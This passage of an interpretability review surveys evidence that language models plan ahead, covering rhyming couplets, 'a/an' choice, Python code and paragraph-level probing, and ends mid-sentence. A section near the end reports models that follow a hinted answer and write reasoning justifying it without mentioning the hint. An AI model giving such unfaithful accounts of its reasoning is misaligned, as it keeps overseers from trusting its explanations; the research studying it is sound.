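This result is much weaker than Haiku's. The model predicts the rhyme word from the final token, so he injected a feature for "around" just where the model was about to choose between "around" and other words. A model that improvises would respond in the same way. The result doesn't count as planning under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, which requires the planned word to be at least two tokens away. The edit also usually had little effect. Across 136 combinations of poem and injected rhyme, the injected rhyme's probability peaked at the final token in 70% of cases,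 but it reached 10% in only nine of them.

Jacopin also looked for the attention heads that carry the decision. In Gemma, the edit had its largest effect on one head in layer 21, whose attention to the position of interest fell from 0.32 to 0.27. The same head was most affected when he repeated the measurement with a larger transcoder, though he used only one prompt each time. In Llama, the most affected head was different for nearly every prompt. These measurements show which heads respond to the edit, but not whether the rhyme depends on them. Testing that would require changing the heads themselves, as Maar and colleagues did.

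He calls the overall pattern "prolepsis", meaning that the model commits to an answer early and no later layer corrects it, even when it is wrong. When he injected a contradictory feature in the last layers of Gemma, the word the model had committed to became more likely. Prolepsis concerns the order of layers within a single prediction. It doesn't show that a model chooses its rhyme several words in advance, and his experiments on the line break suggest that these two models don't.

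### Whether the line leads up to its rhyme

The strongest evidence for backward planning in open models comes from a measure that Maar and colleagues call regeneration. The model supplies a new last word for its second line without seeing the first line. Some of these words will match the original rhyme by chance, so the researchers estimate how many by counting how often the new word belongs to one of the other rhyme families.

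All 23 models did better than this chance level. Steering the models towards a different rhyme gives a further check. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The words "bathed in a golden" suit "light" but not "sing". Across the models, steered lines led back to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led back to theirs.

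Subject matter may also explain some of this. First lines that end in "night" or "light" tend to be about darkness and light, and a second line on the same subject will often end in an "-ight" word whether or not the model planned it. Steering removes part of the problem, because the first line stays the same. But the steering vector is an average over lines ending in words like "night" and "light", so it may carry some of their meaning along with their sound. A vector that makes a line more about light will also make "light" a more likely ending. I don't think this explains the whole effect, but the test can't separate the influence of meaning from that of sound.

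Hanna and Ameisen found less evidence of planning when they traced circuits in the Qwen-3 models. For each model, they took up to 100 couplets that it had rhymed correctly and traced what led to the rhyme word. The larger models show little sign of planning when they start the second line. Near the end of that line, features that represent this position in a line of poetry become active. They cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and carry its rhyme features forward, and the model then writes a word with that sound.

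Researchers tested this account by changing the "near the end" features. Boosting them early in the line made models larger than 0.6B rhyme more than two words sooner than usual, and some kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Suppressing the features made the larger models rhyme less than 20% of the time on couplets that all of them had previously rhymed correctly. The models therefore seem to improvise their rhymes.

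Hanna and Ameisen then tested for backward planning by comparing each model's original second line with the one it wrote when they had switched the rhyme. They removed the last word from both lines and steered the model towards the new rhyme as it finished them. If the model had written the new line to suit the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often there than in the original, but it did so about equally often in both. Without steering, the models finished the new line with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

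The edit did change the words before the rhyme. In the 8B and 14B models, the new line departed from the original sooner than a randomly sampled line did. So a change in these words isn't enough to show that they lead up to the rhyme. The results for these two models leaned slightly towards backward planning, but Hanna and Ameisen don't consider the evidence strong.

They found something closer to Haiku's plan in a small minority of couplets. Most circuits contained only features for sounds, but a few contained a feature for a particular word, which became active before it was time to write it. They call these "say X" features. One for "night", for instance, was active before the model wrote "in the night".

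To see what such features do, the researchers boosted them while the models continued 100 fragments of children's stories. In one continuation, a girl "saw a cat in the night" instead of "saw a cat and started to follow it". Boosting "dream" produced "recurring dream" and "American dream". These are examples of backward planning because the added words prepare for the last one, but they reach back only two or three words. Even in the 14B model, just 10% of the continuations contained the boosted word, made sense and had earlier words that prepared for it. The researchers describe their uncertainty about these features as rather high.

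A model can improvise a line that looks planned, as in the couplet that Nainani and colleagues studied. They gave Haiku's line about the carrot to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, and it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The line rhymes, makes sense and stays on the subject, but when they applied their two-part test at every token, no feature passed.

They then examined by hand the roughly 26,000 combinations of feature and token behind the choice of "habit". One group of features responds to sounds such as "et", and another to expressions of compulsion, such as "had to grab" and "must". Features for "habit" affect the output only at the final token, and suppressing them earlier doesn't change the preceding words. The researchers tentatively suggest that the sound and the idea of compulsion combine at the end of the line, and "habit" is the word that fits both. This is roughly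 how Anthropic's researchers had originally expected Haiku to work.

The detailed result concerns one couplet and one word, so it doesn't show that Gemma 2 2B always improvises. But it agrees with Jacopin's finding that the line break has no influence in the base version of the same model.

### Why the conclusions differ

The disagreement is partly about how much planning it takes to support the claim. Maar and colleagues averaged over thousands of couplets and asked whether each model did better than chance, so a model that prepared for its rhyme in only a small share of couplets could pass. Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in the typical couplet and found little. Planning can be universal, in that every model does some of it, and still be rare within each model.

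The two tests of backward planning also differ in what they can detect. The regeneration test hides the first line from the model, so even a slight hint in the second line may change the result. Hanna and Ameisen evidently kept the first line, since their models finished the original lines with the original rhyme nearly every time. Together, the first line and the steering give the model a strong signal about the rhyme, so a slight hint in the second line might make no visible difference. Their test could therefore miss weak backward planning, while the regeneration test could count a shared subject as planning. None of these five studies ran both tests on the same lines.

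The choice of models also matters. Hanna and Ameisen used only the Qwen3 family so that they could compare sizes fairly, but Qwen3 models are weak at verse. Maar and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B rhymes slightly better than the instruction-tuned Qwen3 8B, and their clearest evidence about mechanisms comes from Gemma. But the choice of models can't account for the whole disagreement, because their 23 models include several from Qwen3, and these also beat chance on the regeneration test.

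I think the most important difference is between planning a sound and planning a word. Maar and colleagues mostly steered models from one rhyme family to another, and counted any word with the right sound as a success. Steering worked much less well when they tried to make a model end its line with "night" and not "light", or the reverse. It changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for a specific word may appear only in larger models.

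A rhyme sound alone gives a model little basis for backward planning, because almost any line can end in some "-ight" word. To choose "like a starving" because it leads to the rhyme, a model must already represent a word like "rabbit". If most open models of this size store only the sound, they could still rhyme and respond to steering, but they would have little basis for adjusting the rest of the line until the last few words. This is close to what Hanna and Ameisen observed.

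The same distinction helps explain why Maar and colleagues could redirect a rhyme with ordinary steering and Jacopin couldn't. Jacopin counted an attempt as a success only if one particular word became the model's top prediction. He also added his vectors at the final token of the prompt, while Maar and colleagues added theirs at the end of the first line. He concludes in his appendix that the top prediction was the wrong thing to measure, and his revised paper no longer makes the general claim that planning is invisible to ordinary steering.

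None of the five studies shows an open model choosing a word at the line break and writing most of a line towards it, as Haiku did with "rabbit". Gemma 3 27B comes closest. It uses the line break and does well on the regeneration test, and steering it towards a single word works at least some of the time.

### How rhyme planning grows with size

Nearly every measure in these studies rises with the number of parameters. Larger models rhyme more often, and probes detect the coming rhyme more clearly at the line breaks. In Qwen-3, switching the rhyme features works only in models with at least about 8 billion parameters, and the larger models have more "say X" features.

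Larger models score higher partly because they are better at rhyming. A model that can't rhyme can't show any sign of planning a rhyme, so it will score low on a test that includes all its couplets. Maar and colleagues found that all their planning measures rose and fell with rhyming ability. When they kept only the cases in which the models rhymed reliably, the measures were less closely correlated. Among these cases, models that acted on the rhyme earlier in the line didn't rhyme any better, and some of them wrote the rhyming word before the line had reached a natural end.

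Jacopin suggests that the number of layers matters more than the number of parameters. Rhyme words fade after the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B but last until the output in Gemma 2 2B, which has ten more layers. He also had Gemma write ten couplets using every layer, then again with some layers skipped. Two couplets rhymed when it used every layer, eight when it skipped layers 24 and 25, and none when it skipped layers 22 to 25. The importance of depth is still only a hypothesis, as he says himself, because there were so few couplets and the two models differ in many other ways.

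Neither size nor depth explains which models use the line break. Within Gemma 3, Ma and Rui found no effect there at 12 billion parameters and a large one at 27 billion. But the smaller Gemma 2 9B uses the line break, and Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in any of the five studies, does not. Llama 3.1 70B also has more layers than Gemma 3 27B (80 versus 62).

How the models split text into tokens might play a part. Gemma 3 treats the comma at the end of a line and the line break as separate tokens, whereas Qwen3 and Llama 3 combine them into one. But the smaller Gemma 3 models split text the same way as the 27B model and don't use the line break. Ma and Rui leave open whether the cause is the 27B model's architecture or its training.

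## Planning in code and in single sentences

The choice between "a" and "an" is a clearer test of planning than a couplet, where many different words could lead up to the same rhyme. A writer needs "an" before "accountant" and "a" before "biologist", so the right article depends on the noun that follows. A model that plans would settle on "accountant" first and write "an" to match it, while a model that improvises would choose whichever article is more likely in general, usually "a", and then find a noun that fits, such as "bookkeeper".

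### Choosing "a" or "an"

Hanna and Ameisen tested this on the Qwen-3 models with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". They put a finished example before each prompt ("Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist"), because without one the models didn't continue with an article. Their dataset has 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 require "a" and 105 require "an".

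A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so the researchers measured recall for each article separately. Recall is the share of prompts calling for an article on which the model predicts that article. Every model had a recall above 0.8 for "a". For "an", recall was zero in the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, higher in those with 4 and 8 billion, and above 0.8 only at 14 billion.

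When the researchers supplied the right article, even the smaller models wrote the expected noun more often than not. But they couldn't use the noun one word earlier to choose the article themselves.

In the 14B model, the circuit for "an" starts with features for accounting and accountants, which are active at the prompt's last token, "is". These features activate others that make "accountant" more probable, and those in turn activate features that make "an" more probable. As with "rabbit" in Haiku, the features for the planned noun are the ordinary ones for that word.

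To test this on the whole dataset, the researchers selected such features automatically, taking those active at "is" that either make the planned noun more probable or respond to it in five of the ten texts that activate them most. When they set these features to zero on prompts that a model had got right, the probability of "an" fell. When they multiplied the features by five on prompts that it had got wrong, the probability rose sharply. This worked in the 4B and 8B models too, which suggests that they have the same mechanism in a weaker form. When these two models fail to write "an", far fewer of these features are active than when they succeed.

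Neither edit had much effect on prompts that call for "a", as expected if "a" is the default. A model with no plan will write "a" and usually be right, so removing the plan for "biologist" does no harm. The model needs the plan only when the coming noun requires the rarer "an".

The boosting result is more persuasive than the zeroing result, because an edit that only damages a model rarely makes it more accurate. Zeroing random features also sometimes hurt the models' performance, but boosting random features never helped.

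Hanna and Ameisen also tested a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" features raise the probability of "an" directly. They repeated the edits while holding all other features fixed. The effects were much weaker, and boosting now hurt about as often as it helped. So the noun features must work largely through the features for "an".

The noun features don't prompt the models to add an article, though. When the researchers boosted these features in fragments of children's stories, the models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. In the original prompts, the sentence already needs an article, and the planned noun only determines which one. This is backward planning by the definition in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, but the models are choosing between two forms of one word.

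*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) provides some independent support. Its probe uses the activations from which a model chooses "a" or "an" to predict the word after the article. In the late layers, the model's own prediction was among the probe's top five tokens about 90% of the time, far more often than for random tokens. But the test included only cases where the model had predicted both the article and the next word correctly. It also shows only that the activations contain information about the noun, whereas the Qwen-3 edits show that the model uses it.

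### Verbs, genders and measure words

Hanna and Ameisen used a second task to address the possibility that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit, like a long word that spans two tokens, so that writing "an" is just starting the word. In this task, the model has to continue a text like "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there". The right continuation is "is 1", and it is much less plausible that a model stores this as one unit. They also tried a third task in Spanish, where the article "el" or "la" depends on the gender of the noun that follows.

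| Task | Examples | Rarer form | Recall of the rarer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | 458 | an | zero up to 1.7B, above 0.8 at 14B |
| is / are | 360 | is | just below chance at 4B, perfect from 8B |
| el / la | 411 | la | rises with size but never exceeds 0.6 |

The verb task separates planning from arithmetic particularly well. Given the right verb, every model wrote the right number. The smaller models also wrote the right number after the wrong verb, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction, but evidently didn't use the result to choose the verb. When the 14B and 32B models were given the wrong verb, they often wrote an incorrect number that agreed with it.

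Edits to the number features had much the same effect as the edits for nouns, and again worked only for the rarer form. The circuits contain features for 1, 2 and 3 more often than for larger numbers. Small numbers may have special representations because they are common, or the transcoders may have missed the features for larger ones.

The experiment failed in Spanish. The edits had little effect because the models had few features for the planned noun, and those features responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender. The researchers suspect that Qwen-3 is not very good at Spanish.

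It is better at Chinese, which requires a measure word between a number and a noun, somewhat like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". The right measure word depends on the noun. The researchers wrote ten sentences that stop just before the measure word, then suppressed the features for one sentence's noun and boosted those for another's. The measure word changed to match the new noun in 20% of cases in the smallest models and 52% in the best. The effect was about half as large when the other features were held fixed, so some of it was direct, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns. Ten sentences are limited evidence, but they suggest that this kind of planning isn't limited to English articles.

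### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues used ordinary steering to test how all 23 of their models choose between "a" and "an". They chose ten pairs of nouns that need different articles, such as "eye" and "heart", and collected questions that strongly suggest one noun or the other. They computed the steering vectors as they had for rhymes, using 13 questions per noun, and added them at a single token, usually the last word of a new question.

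In every model, steering from "eye" to "heart" made the model write "an" less often and "a" more often, and steering from "heart" to "eye" did the reverse. The effect on the noun itself was weaker. When a question strongly suggested "eye", steering produced "heart" far less often than questions about hearts did. Steering worked better on neutral questions such as "What large mammal is endangered?", which could be answered with "elephant" or "whale".

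Maar and colleagues count the change of article as backward planning, but I think the experiment allows another explanation. The answers to the questions about eyes all begin with "an", and those to the questions about hearts all begin with "a". A vector computed from the difference between the two sets could therefore encode the article as well as the noun, and change the article without any plan for the noun. The new article would then make the old noun unlikely, since few texts contain "a eye".

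They checked for something similar in a small experiment with Gemma 3 27B. One question was "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", with an answer that began "Now there". Steering towards the answer 1 made the model write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. If the model were improvising, it would have written the wrong number only because it had already written the wrong verb. To test this, they supplied "is" themselves, without steering, and the model never wrote "1". Steering must therefore have affected the number in some way other than through the verb.

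This rules out one kind of improvisation, but the vector could still carry the verb and the number separately. The result also depends heavily on the question. Across the test questions whose answer was 3, steering produced "is" only 9.4% of the time and "1" 9.0%. There were ten test questions for each answer, so the question about the keys could account for almost all of the 9.4%. In the other direction, steering changed "is" to "are" about half the time but never changed the number to 3.

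The transcoder experiments on Qwen-3 are better evidence that the noun determines the article, because they edit features for the noun and trace the effect through features for the article. The steering experiments suggest that something similar happens in many more models. It probably uses a different mechanism from rhyme, since the attention heads that carry the rhyme contribute little to answering questions.

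### A search for plans in Python code

Code is a good place to look for longer plans because writing a function often requires preparing for something several tokens ahead, and an automatic test can check whether the function works. Nainani and colleagues applied their two-part test to Gemma-2-2B as it wrote short Python functions. For each token the model wrote, they kept the smallest set of features that could restore at least 60% of the model's prediction with every other feature set to zero. A feature in this set counted as pointing to a future token if the logit lens ranked that token among its top ten. They suppressed these features in groups, at several strengths. When a group passed the test, they worked backwards through the positions where it was active to find the earliest feature whose suppression still removed the future token.

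The whole study took about 250 hours of processor time, nearly all of it spent on suppressing features.

The problems came from MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a collection of 974 short exercises with tests. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B solves 120 of them, and the researchers analysed the first 60. They labelled 13 (about a fifth) as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. Even within one problem, the model could plan for one token and improvise the next. The base model solved all 11 improvised problems but only 54% of the planned ones.

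### The comma in a sort call

One of the planned problems asks for a function that sorts a list of school subjects and marks by mark. The model wrote `return sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`. Python counts from zero, so `x[1]` is the second item in each pair, which is the mark. If the model had closed the bracket after `sorted(marks`, the function would have sorted by subject name. To sort by mark, the model needed a comma there, followed by the instruction that contains the "1".

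In the circuit for the comma, Nainani and colleagues found features that point to the "1" eight tokens later. When they suppressed the earliest of these, at the word "sorted", the model closed the bracket and ended the function, which then failed its test. This fits the idea of backward planning well, because the model can write the "1" only if it first writes the comma instead of closing the bracket. The feature can't simply be tracking an earlier "1", because the digit doesn't appear in the problem or in the code up to that point.

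But this feature is in the first of the model's 26 layers, where the model has had only one round of attention to bring in information from earlier words. The feature may reflect little more than the fact that `x[1]` often follows "sorted" in Python code. If so, it would be a learned association that helps with this problem, and calling it a plan made for the problem would be too strong.

### The formula for tetrahedral numbers

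Another problem asks for the *n*th tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with *n* layers. The model wrote the correct formula, `(n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)) // 6`. In the circuit for the formula's opening bracket, the researchers found features that point to the "2" in `n + 2`. When they suppressed these features, the model instead wrote `tetrahedral_number(n-1) + 1`, which is valid Python that calls the function again on a smaller number, but it just returns *n*.

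The appendix to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* lists the suppressed token as "1", but the main text lists it as "2". The "1" is presumably an error, because the test requires the suppressed token to disappear and the new output contains two 1s.

A more serious problem is that the search traced the start of the plan to the word "find" in the instruction "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number". Information in a transformer moves only from earlier positions to later ones, so the activations at "find" can't depend on the words after it. They would be the same if the task were to find a prime number, so the feature there can't be a plan for this formula. A strong edit at that position evidently affects later computation, and features at later positions may well hold a real plan. But working backwards to the earliest feature doesn't reliably show where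 a plan forms.

A third problem avoids this difficulty. The model has to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number, and it starts by sorting them with `digits.sort()`. A feature for "sort" is active in layer 17 at the indentation just before this line, after the model has read the whole problem. Suppressing the feature made the model begin with `max_num = 0` and write a loop that returns the largest single digit. When the model writes "digits", the plan reaches only two tokens past its position, much shorter than the one in the sort call. I find this example the most convincing of the three because the feature is in a plausible place and the new program is a sensible solution to a different problem.

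### Whether suppression just breaks the output

The researchers subtracted large multiples of the features' directions, typically 60 to 100 times. Edits this strong sometimes wrecked the output. In the problem about digits, they found features that point to a minus sign later in the function. Suppressing these at a strength of 80 made the model write one confused line followed by a long column of quotation marks. The features formally passed the test, because the minus sign disappeared and the words before it changed. In another part of the tetrahedral problem, suppressing an opening bracket produced an endless run of "the".

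Nainani and colleagues labelled such cases "can't say" and excluded them, along with cases where the future token had already appeared. In a function that checks whether numbers are divisible by *k*, for example, features active before `==` point to a later "for", but the model had already written "for" in the line above. Excluding these cases is sensible, but the researchers must judge when an output has become nonsense. They suggest that a measure of repetition or improbability could automate this judgement.

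Removing gibberish doesn't fully answer the objection, because a strong edit could also damage the model slightly, and it might then fall back on simpler and more common code. All three new outputs look like that: a closed bracket, a short recursion and a standard loop for finding a maximum. Nainani and colleagues report no comparison with random directions of the same size, which would show how often an edit of this strength produces such code anyway. One case does count against the objection, because damage alone would be unlikely to produce the result. The base version of the model wrote a wrong formula for tetrahedral numbers, and suppressing features for a minus sign led it to write the right one.

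The features are another source of doubt. Some that passed the test had only one future token among their top ten, and the other nine seemed unrelated to the task. Future tokens in code are often digits, brackets and signs, which are so common that a feature could have one in its top ten by chance. The researchers also studied the instruction-tuned model using autoencoders trained on the base model, which may have made the results slightly less precise.

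### Newer work on larger coding tasks

The more recent studies of code cover longer tasks, but they read activations without changing them. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) studied agents, models that work on a program over dozens of steps of reasoning, editing and testing. They trained probes to predict properties of the program, such as whether it would pass its tests. For the current program, the probes reached an AUC of up to 0.83 on correctness, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes for edits the agent had not yet made did better than chance up to about 25 steps in advance.

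*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a similar result for single answers. Before the model has written any code, a probe on the last token of the prompt can predict whether the code will pass its tests. Prompt length also predicts this to some extent, but the probe's signal remained after the study controlled for length.

Both results could occur without a plan. A probe that detects how hard a problem is will predict failure even if the model hasn't represented any of the code to come. An agent also reads its own earlier reasoning, so its activations may reflect a plan it has already written down. Ma and Rui found with rhymes that activations can contain information about later text at a position where changing them doesn't affect that text. To find a hidden plan, researchers would need to change the activations and get predictably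 different code. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on a coding model larger than Gemma-2-2B.

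## How far ahead the evidence reaches: paragraphs, stories and whole answers

The plans in the couplets and Python functions reach about eight tokens ahead, roughly a line of text. In a story, a clue can come hundreds of tokens before the event it prepares for. Most researchers looking for planning at longer distances have tried to use a model's activations to predict what it will write. Fewer have changed the activations to see whether the text changes, so the evidence for planning gets weaker as the distance grows.

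### The next few tokens

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much a single activation in GPT-J-6B, an open base model with 28 layers, reveals about the tokens to come. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model writes "New", then "York", then "City". The researchers took the activation at "in" from one layer and tried to recover the later tokens from it. They did this at 1,000 positions in ordinary text where the model had predicted the next token correctly, looking up to four tokens ahead.

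The study's best method inserts the activation into a separate run of the model, where ten vectors take the place of a prompt. These vectors are trained to make the model's continuation match the original as closely as possible. At its best, with activations from the middle layers, this method predicted more than 48% of later tokens correctly. A baseline that guesses from the previous token alone got 20.1% for the token two places ahead.

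Accuracy fell slowly with distance. For names that span several tokens, it was 44% two tokens ahead, 42% three ahead and 37% four ahead. Pal and colleagues found similar or slightly higher accuracy for text in general.

These figures overstate how much of the future a single activation contains, because the method also supplies the tokens in between. To test whether the activation at "in" leads to "City", the method gives the model "New York" and has it predict the next token. A plain linear map from the activation to the later token isn't given those tokens, and in layer 14, where the trained vectors worked best, it predicted only about a quarter of tokens correctly two places ahead.

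The method also did much better when the model was confident. Two tokens ahead, its accuracy was 26% when the model's confidence was below 30%, and 95% when it was above 90%. So many of the correct predictions may be of familiar phrases. For example, the activations at "Marty McFly from" already point to "Back to the Future". Pal and colleagues don't describe these results as planning.

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports a similarly short reach in written reasoning. Its probes predict each of the next eight tokens in a chain of thought, and a prediction counts as correct if the true token is among the probe's top five. Even with this lenient scoring, accuracy was above 50% only for the next two tokens. It stayed high for longer only in tasks with repetitive reasoning, such as working out whether a count is odd or even.

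*Internal Planning in Language Models* found that the distance also depended on the task, though it measured statistical association, not causation. When models wrote strings that follow the rules of an artificial grammar, the link between their processing of the prompt and their later states faded within a few tokens. When they had to find a path through a network, the link stayed level or grew stronger. This makes sense because a grammar mostly constrains neighbouring tokens, whereas a wrong first turn can make the destination unreachable. A figure like "two tokens ahead" therefore describes a model on a particular task, and there may be no single planning horizon.

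### Properties of a whole answer

A model could have a rough idea of where its answer is going without representing the exact words. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked for this by predicting general properties of an answer from the activations at the end of the prompt. They used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families, in both base and post-trained versions. They trained probes for six properties:

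- the number of tokens in the answer;
- the number of steps in the solution to a maths problem;
- the animal that the model introduces in the next sentence of a story;
- the option it picks in a multiple-choice question after explaining its choice;
- whether its answer to a hard question is correct;
- whether its verdict on a factual claim is right.

For the first two, the predictions correlated with the true numbers. For the other four, the probes did better than random guessing, which would be right about a quarter of the time for the four animals and a fifth for the five options. Probes trained on one set of prompts also worked on another, though less well, so they hadn't only learned the quirks of one dataset. The researchers then tested larger post-trained models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on answer length and the choice of animal. Within each family, the probes did better on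 larger models, but a larger model from one family didn't always beat a smaller one from another.

Some of these predictions reach less far ahead than "whole answer" suggests. The animal appears in the next sentence, and the multiple-choice prompt for post-trained models asks for just one short sentence of explanation. A model wouldn't normally plan whether its answer will be correct.

A bigger problem is that much about the answer can be predicted from the prompt alone. A question about why oceans matter to the global ecosystem needs a longer reply than a question about the capital of France. A complicated maths problem needs more steps than a simple one, and a hard question is more likely to get a wrong answer. Random guessing uses none of this information, so beating it doesn't show that the model has planned anything about its answer. A fairer baseline would be a predictor that uses only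 the text of the prompt, like the ones Jung and colleagues used for stories.

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* gives some reason to think that apparent planning depends on how much the prompt reveals about the answer. In the odd-or-even task, activations at the start of the reasoning predicted how long it would be, but that length is roughly proportional to the length of the input. In commonsense questions, where the prompt is less informative, the study found no sign of a precise overall plan at the start.

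Dong and colleagues also had the models estimate the length of their own answers before writing them. The base models' estimates were almost unrelated to the true lengths, and the post-trained models' estimates were only slightly better. The probes did much better than either. The researchers take this to mean that models encode more of a plan than they can report. But the probes had been trained on many examples of prompts and answer lengths, while the models had at most a few examples in the prompt, so the probes might have done better only because they had more examples to learn from.

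Dong and colleagues also applied the probes at several points during the answer. Accuracy was high at the start, lower in the middle and higher again near the end. They suggest that the model starts with an overview, then concentrates on the next few words, and finally returns to the overall plan as the text makes it clearer. However, they had trained these probes on activations from the end of the prompt, so accuracy could fall in the middle just because the model represents the same information differently there.

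### The topic of the next paragraph

Pochinkov and colleagues tried to recover the content of a whole paragraph. They had Llama 3.2 3B write up to a million short documents and saved its activations at the blank lines between paragraphs. They decoded these activations in two ways. In the first, they copied the activations into a run of the same model with only a blank line as its prompt, and let it write up to 128 tokens. In the second, a trained linear map turned the activations into a summary vector, from which a separate program wrote a paragraph.

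The table compares the decoded paragraphs with the ones Llama originally wrote. The similarity score comes from a model that compares the meanings of texts, and another model rated how well the subjects and details matched. A dash marks a comparison the researchers don't report.

| What the decoder had to work with | Similarity | At least a related subject | Some supporting details in common |
|---|---|---|---|
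| Nothing | 0.20 | 4% | – |
| Activations, continued by Llama | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Activations, through the linear map | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| First five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 | – | 17% |
| First ten tokens of the paragraph | – | 51% | – |
| All the preceding text | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

Measured by similarity, the activations help about as much as seeing the paragraph's first five tokens would. The claim that small models look five or more tokens ahead is based on this comparison, which doesn't mean that the researchers could read those five tokens from the activations.

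The results for subject matter are harder to interpret, because the prompts gave a title and some topics to cover, and so stated the document's general subject from the start. A decoder that recovered only that general subject would often be right about the subject of the next paragraph and usually wrong about the details, and the linear map performs much like this. A useful comparison would be a decoder given the prompt but not the activations.

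Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to predict an outline of the whole document from the activations just after the prompt. The predicted outline was on at least a related subject 54% of the time, but shared at least basic details with the true outline only 24% of the time. They conclude that the model either doesn't plan at this scale or doesn't store the plan in a form that a linear map can extract.

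Another experiment supports the idea that models do little long-range planning. The researchers used Gemma 2 9B and pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain followed by ancient Mayan architecture. They copied activations from tokens around the paragraph break into an otherwise empty run and measured how closely the resulting text matched the second topic. Averaged over 20 pairs, similarity was 0.12 for tokens before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The model seems to prepare for the new paragraph only when it reaches the break.

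This is consistent with the line break being important in some couplets, but the method may miss plans for later text. If researchers copy an activation from the middle of a paragraph about blockchain, the model will naturally keep writing about blockchain. The activation could still contain information about Mayan architecture that doesn't affect the output yet.

They also intervened on the activations in a task where the model had to write a paragraph about cleaning a house, then one about either kidney disease or monster trucks. At the break between the paragraphs, they combined activations from some layers of the kidney disease run with activations from the remaining layers of the monster truck run. Layers 25 to 35 (out of 42) had the most influence on which topic the model then wrote about. But the model again had no prompt in this run, so the result shows only that these activations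 can set the topic when the model has no other information about it. In ordinary writing, the prompt names the second topic and the model can look back at it, so it may not need a stored plan. Pochinkov and colleagues leave open how much the signals they decode affect what the model writes.

### Changing the activations in a longer text

Hanna and Ameisen used the animal task of Dong and colleagues when they swapped activations between story prompts and rarely got the other story's animal. The swap did affect the output, because replacing every layer at the last position guaranteed that the model's first new token would be the one from the other story. But the animal changed, to any other animal, in fewer than 30% of cases.

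This is good evidence against a plan stored entirely at the end of the prompt. But replacing the activations at one position can miss a plan that the model has spread across many positions, and this problem gets worse as the text gets longer. Replacing them at every position amounts to giving the model a different prompt, so it will change the story whether or not the model had a plan.

A better test would use features or steering vectors to change only the model's representation of the later event, wherever it appears in the activations. Suppose a model is writing a mystery in which the gardener turns out to be the thief. Before any clue has appeared, researchers would suppress the representation of the gardener as the thief and boost one of the cook in that role. If the model had planned the ending, it should now reveal the cook as the thief, and the clues before the reveal should point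 to the cook. A reader who saw only the text before the reveal would then suspect the cook more often than if the researchers had made a random change of the same size to the activations.

The test needs the clues, because a change in the ending alone would show only forward planning. The steering experiments of Jung and colleagues, which changed stories written by OLMo, are a step toward this test. But they test whether a representation of a coming event can affect the story, which is easier to establish than whether the model wrote earlier sentences to prepare for that event.

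### Working back from a hinted answer

Longer plans are easier to look for in written reasoning, because it leads up to a definite answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a maths problem along with a hint about the answer. The model worked back from the hinted answer and wrote intermediate steps that would reach it, instead of calculating forward from the problem. This is the clearest example of backward planning beyond a single line of text, since the hinted answer affects the steps written before it.

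Haiku had to come up with "rabbit" itself in the couplet, but here the user supplied the answer, and the model only had to look back at the prompt to find out where its reasoning should end. Under the test used by Nainani and colleagues, such a case would count as "can't say", because the future token already appears in the prompt. So the example is better evidence of how a model adjusts earlier text to suit a goal than of whether it can choose a distant goal and remember it.

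It is also a single calculation with a few steps. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied similar behaviour on a larger scale, using multiple-choice questions with a hint that favours one option. Models from several families sometimes switched to the hinted option and wrote reasoning that justified it without mentioning the hint. Probes could predict this from the activations before the model had written any reasoning. However, the probes could be detecting the model's uncertainty about the question, which would make it more likely to follow a hint.

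Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, conclude that post-trained models often determine their answer before they start to write out their reasoning, even without hints. They used steering as well as probes, so their evidence is causal as well as predictive. A chain of thought can be far longer than a line of verse, so this may be the longest-range forward planning with causal support.

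But an early answer isn't always a plan for the text that leads to it. If a question is easy, a model may work out the answer while reading the question and then write the same reasoning it would have written anyway, much as it can represent "Austin" before writing "is". To show backward planning, researchers would need to change the early answer and find that the reasoning changes to support the new one. Wrong answers are the most informative, because correct reasoning wouldn't lead to them.

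## Why predicting the next token already produces some planning

In the first stage of training, a language model gets a separate penalty, called the loss, for each token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token is "an", the loss is 0.11 if the model gave it a probability of 90%, and 1.61 if the model gave it 20%. The loss on each token doesn't depend on later words, so it isn't obvious why a model trained this way would represent "accountant" before writing "an".

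### How later tokens shape earlier positions

Training adjusts the weights by following the gradient, the direction of change that reduces the total loss fastest. The model uses the activations at each position to predict the next token, but later positions also read them through attention. So changing how the model computes the activations at position *i* can alter the loss at *i* and at every position after it. Written out, the gradient is

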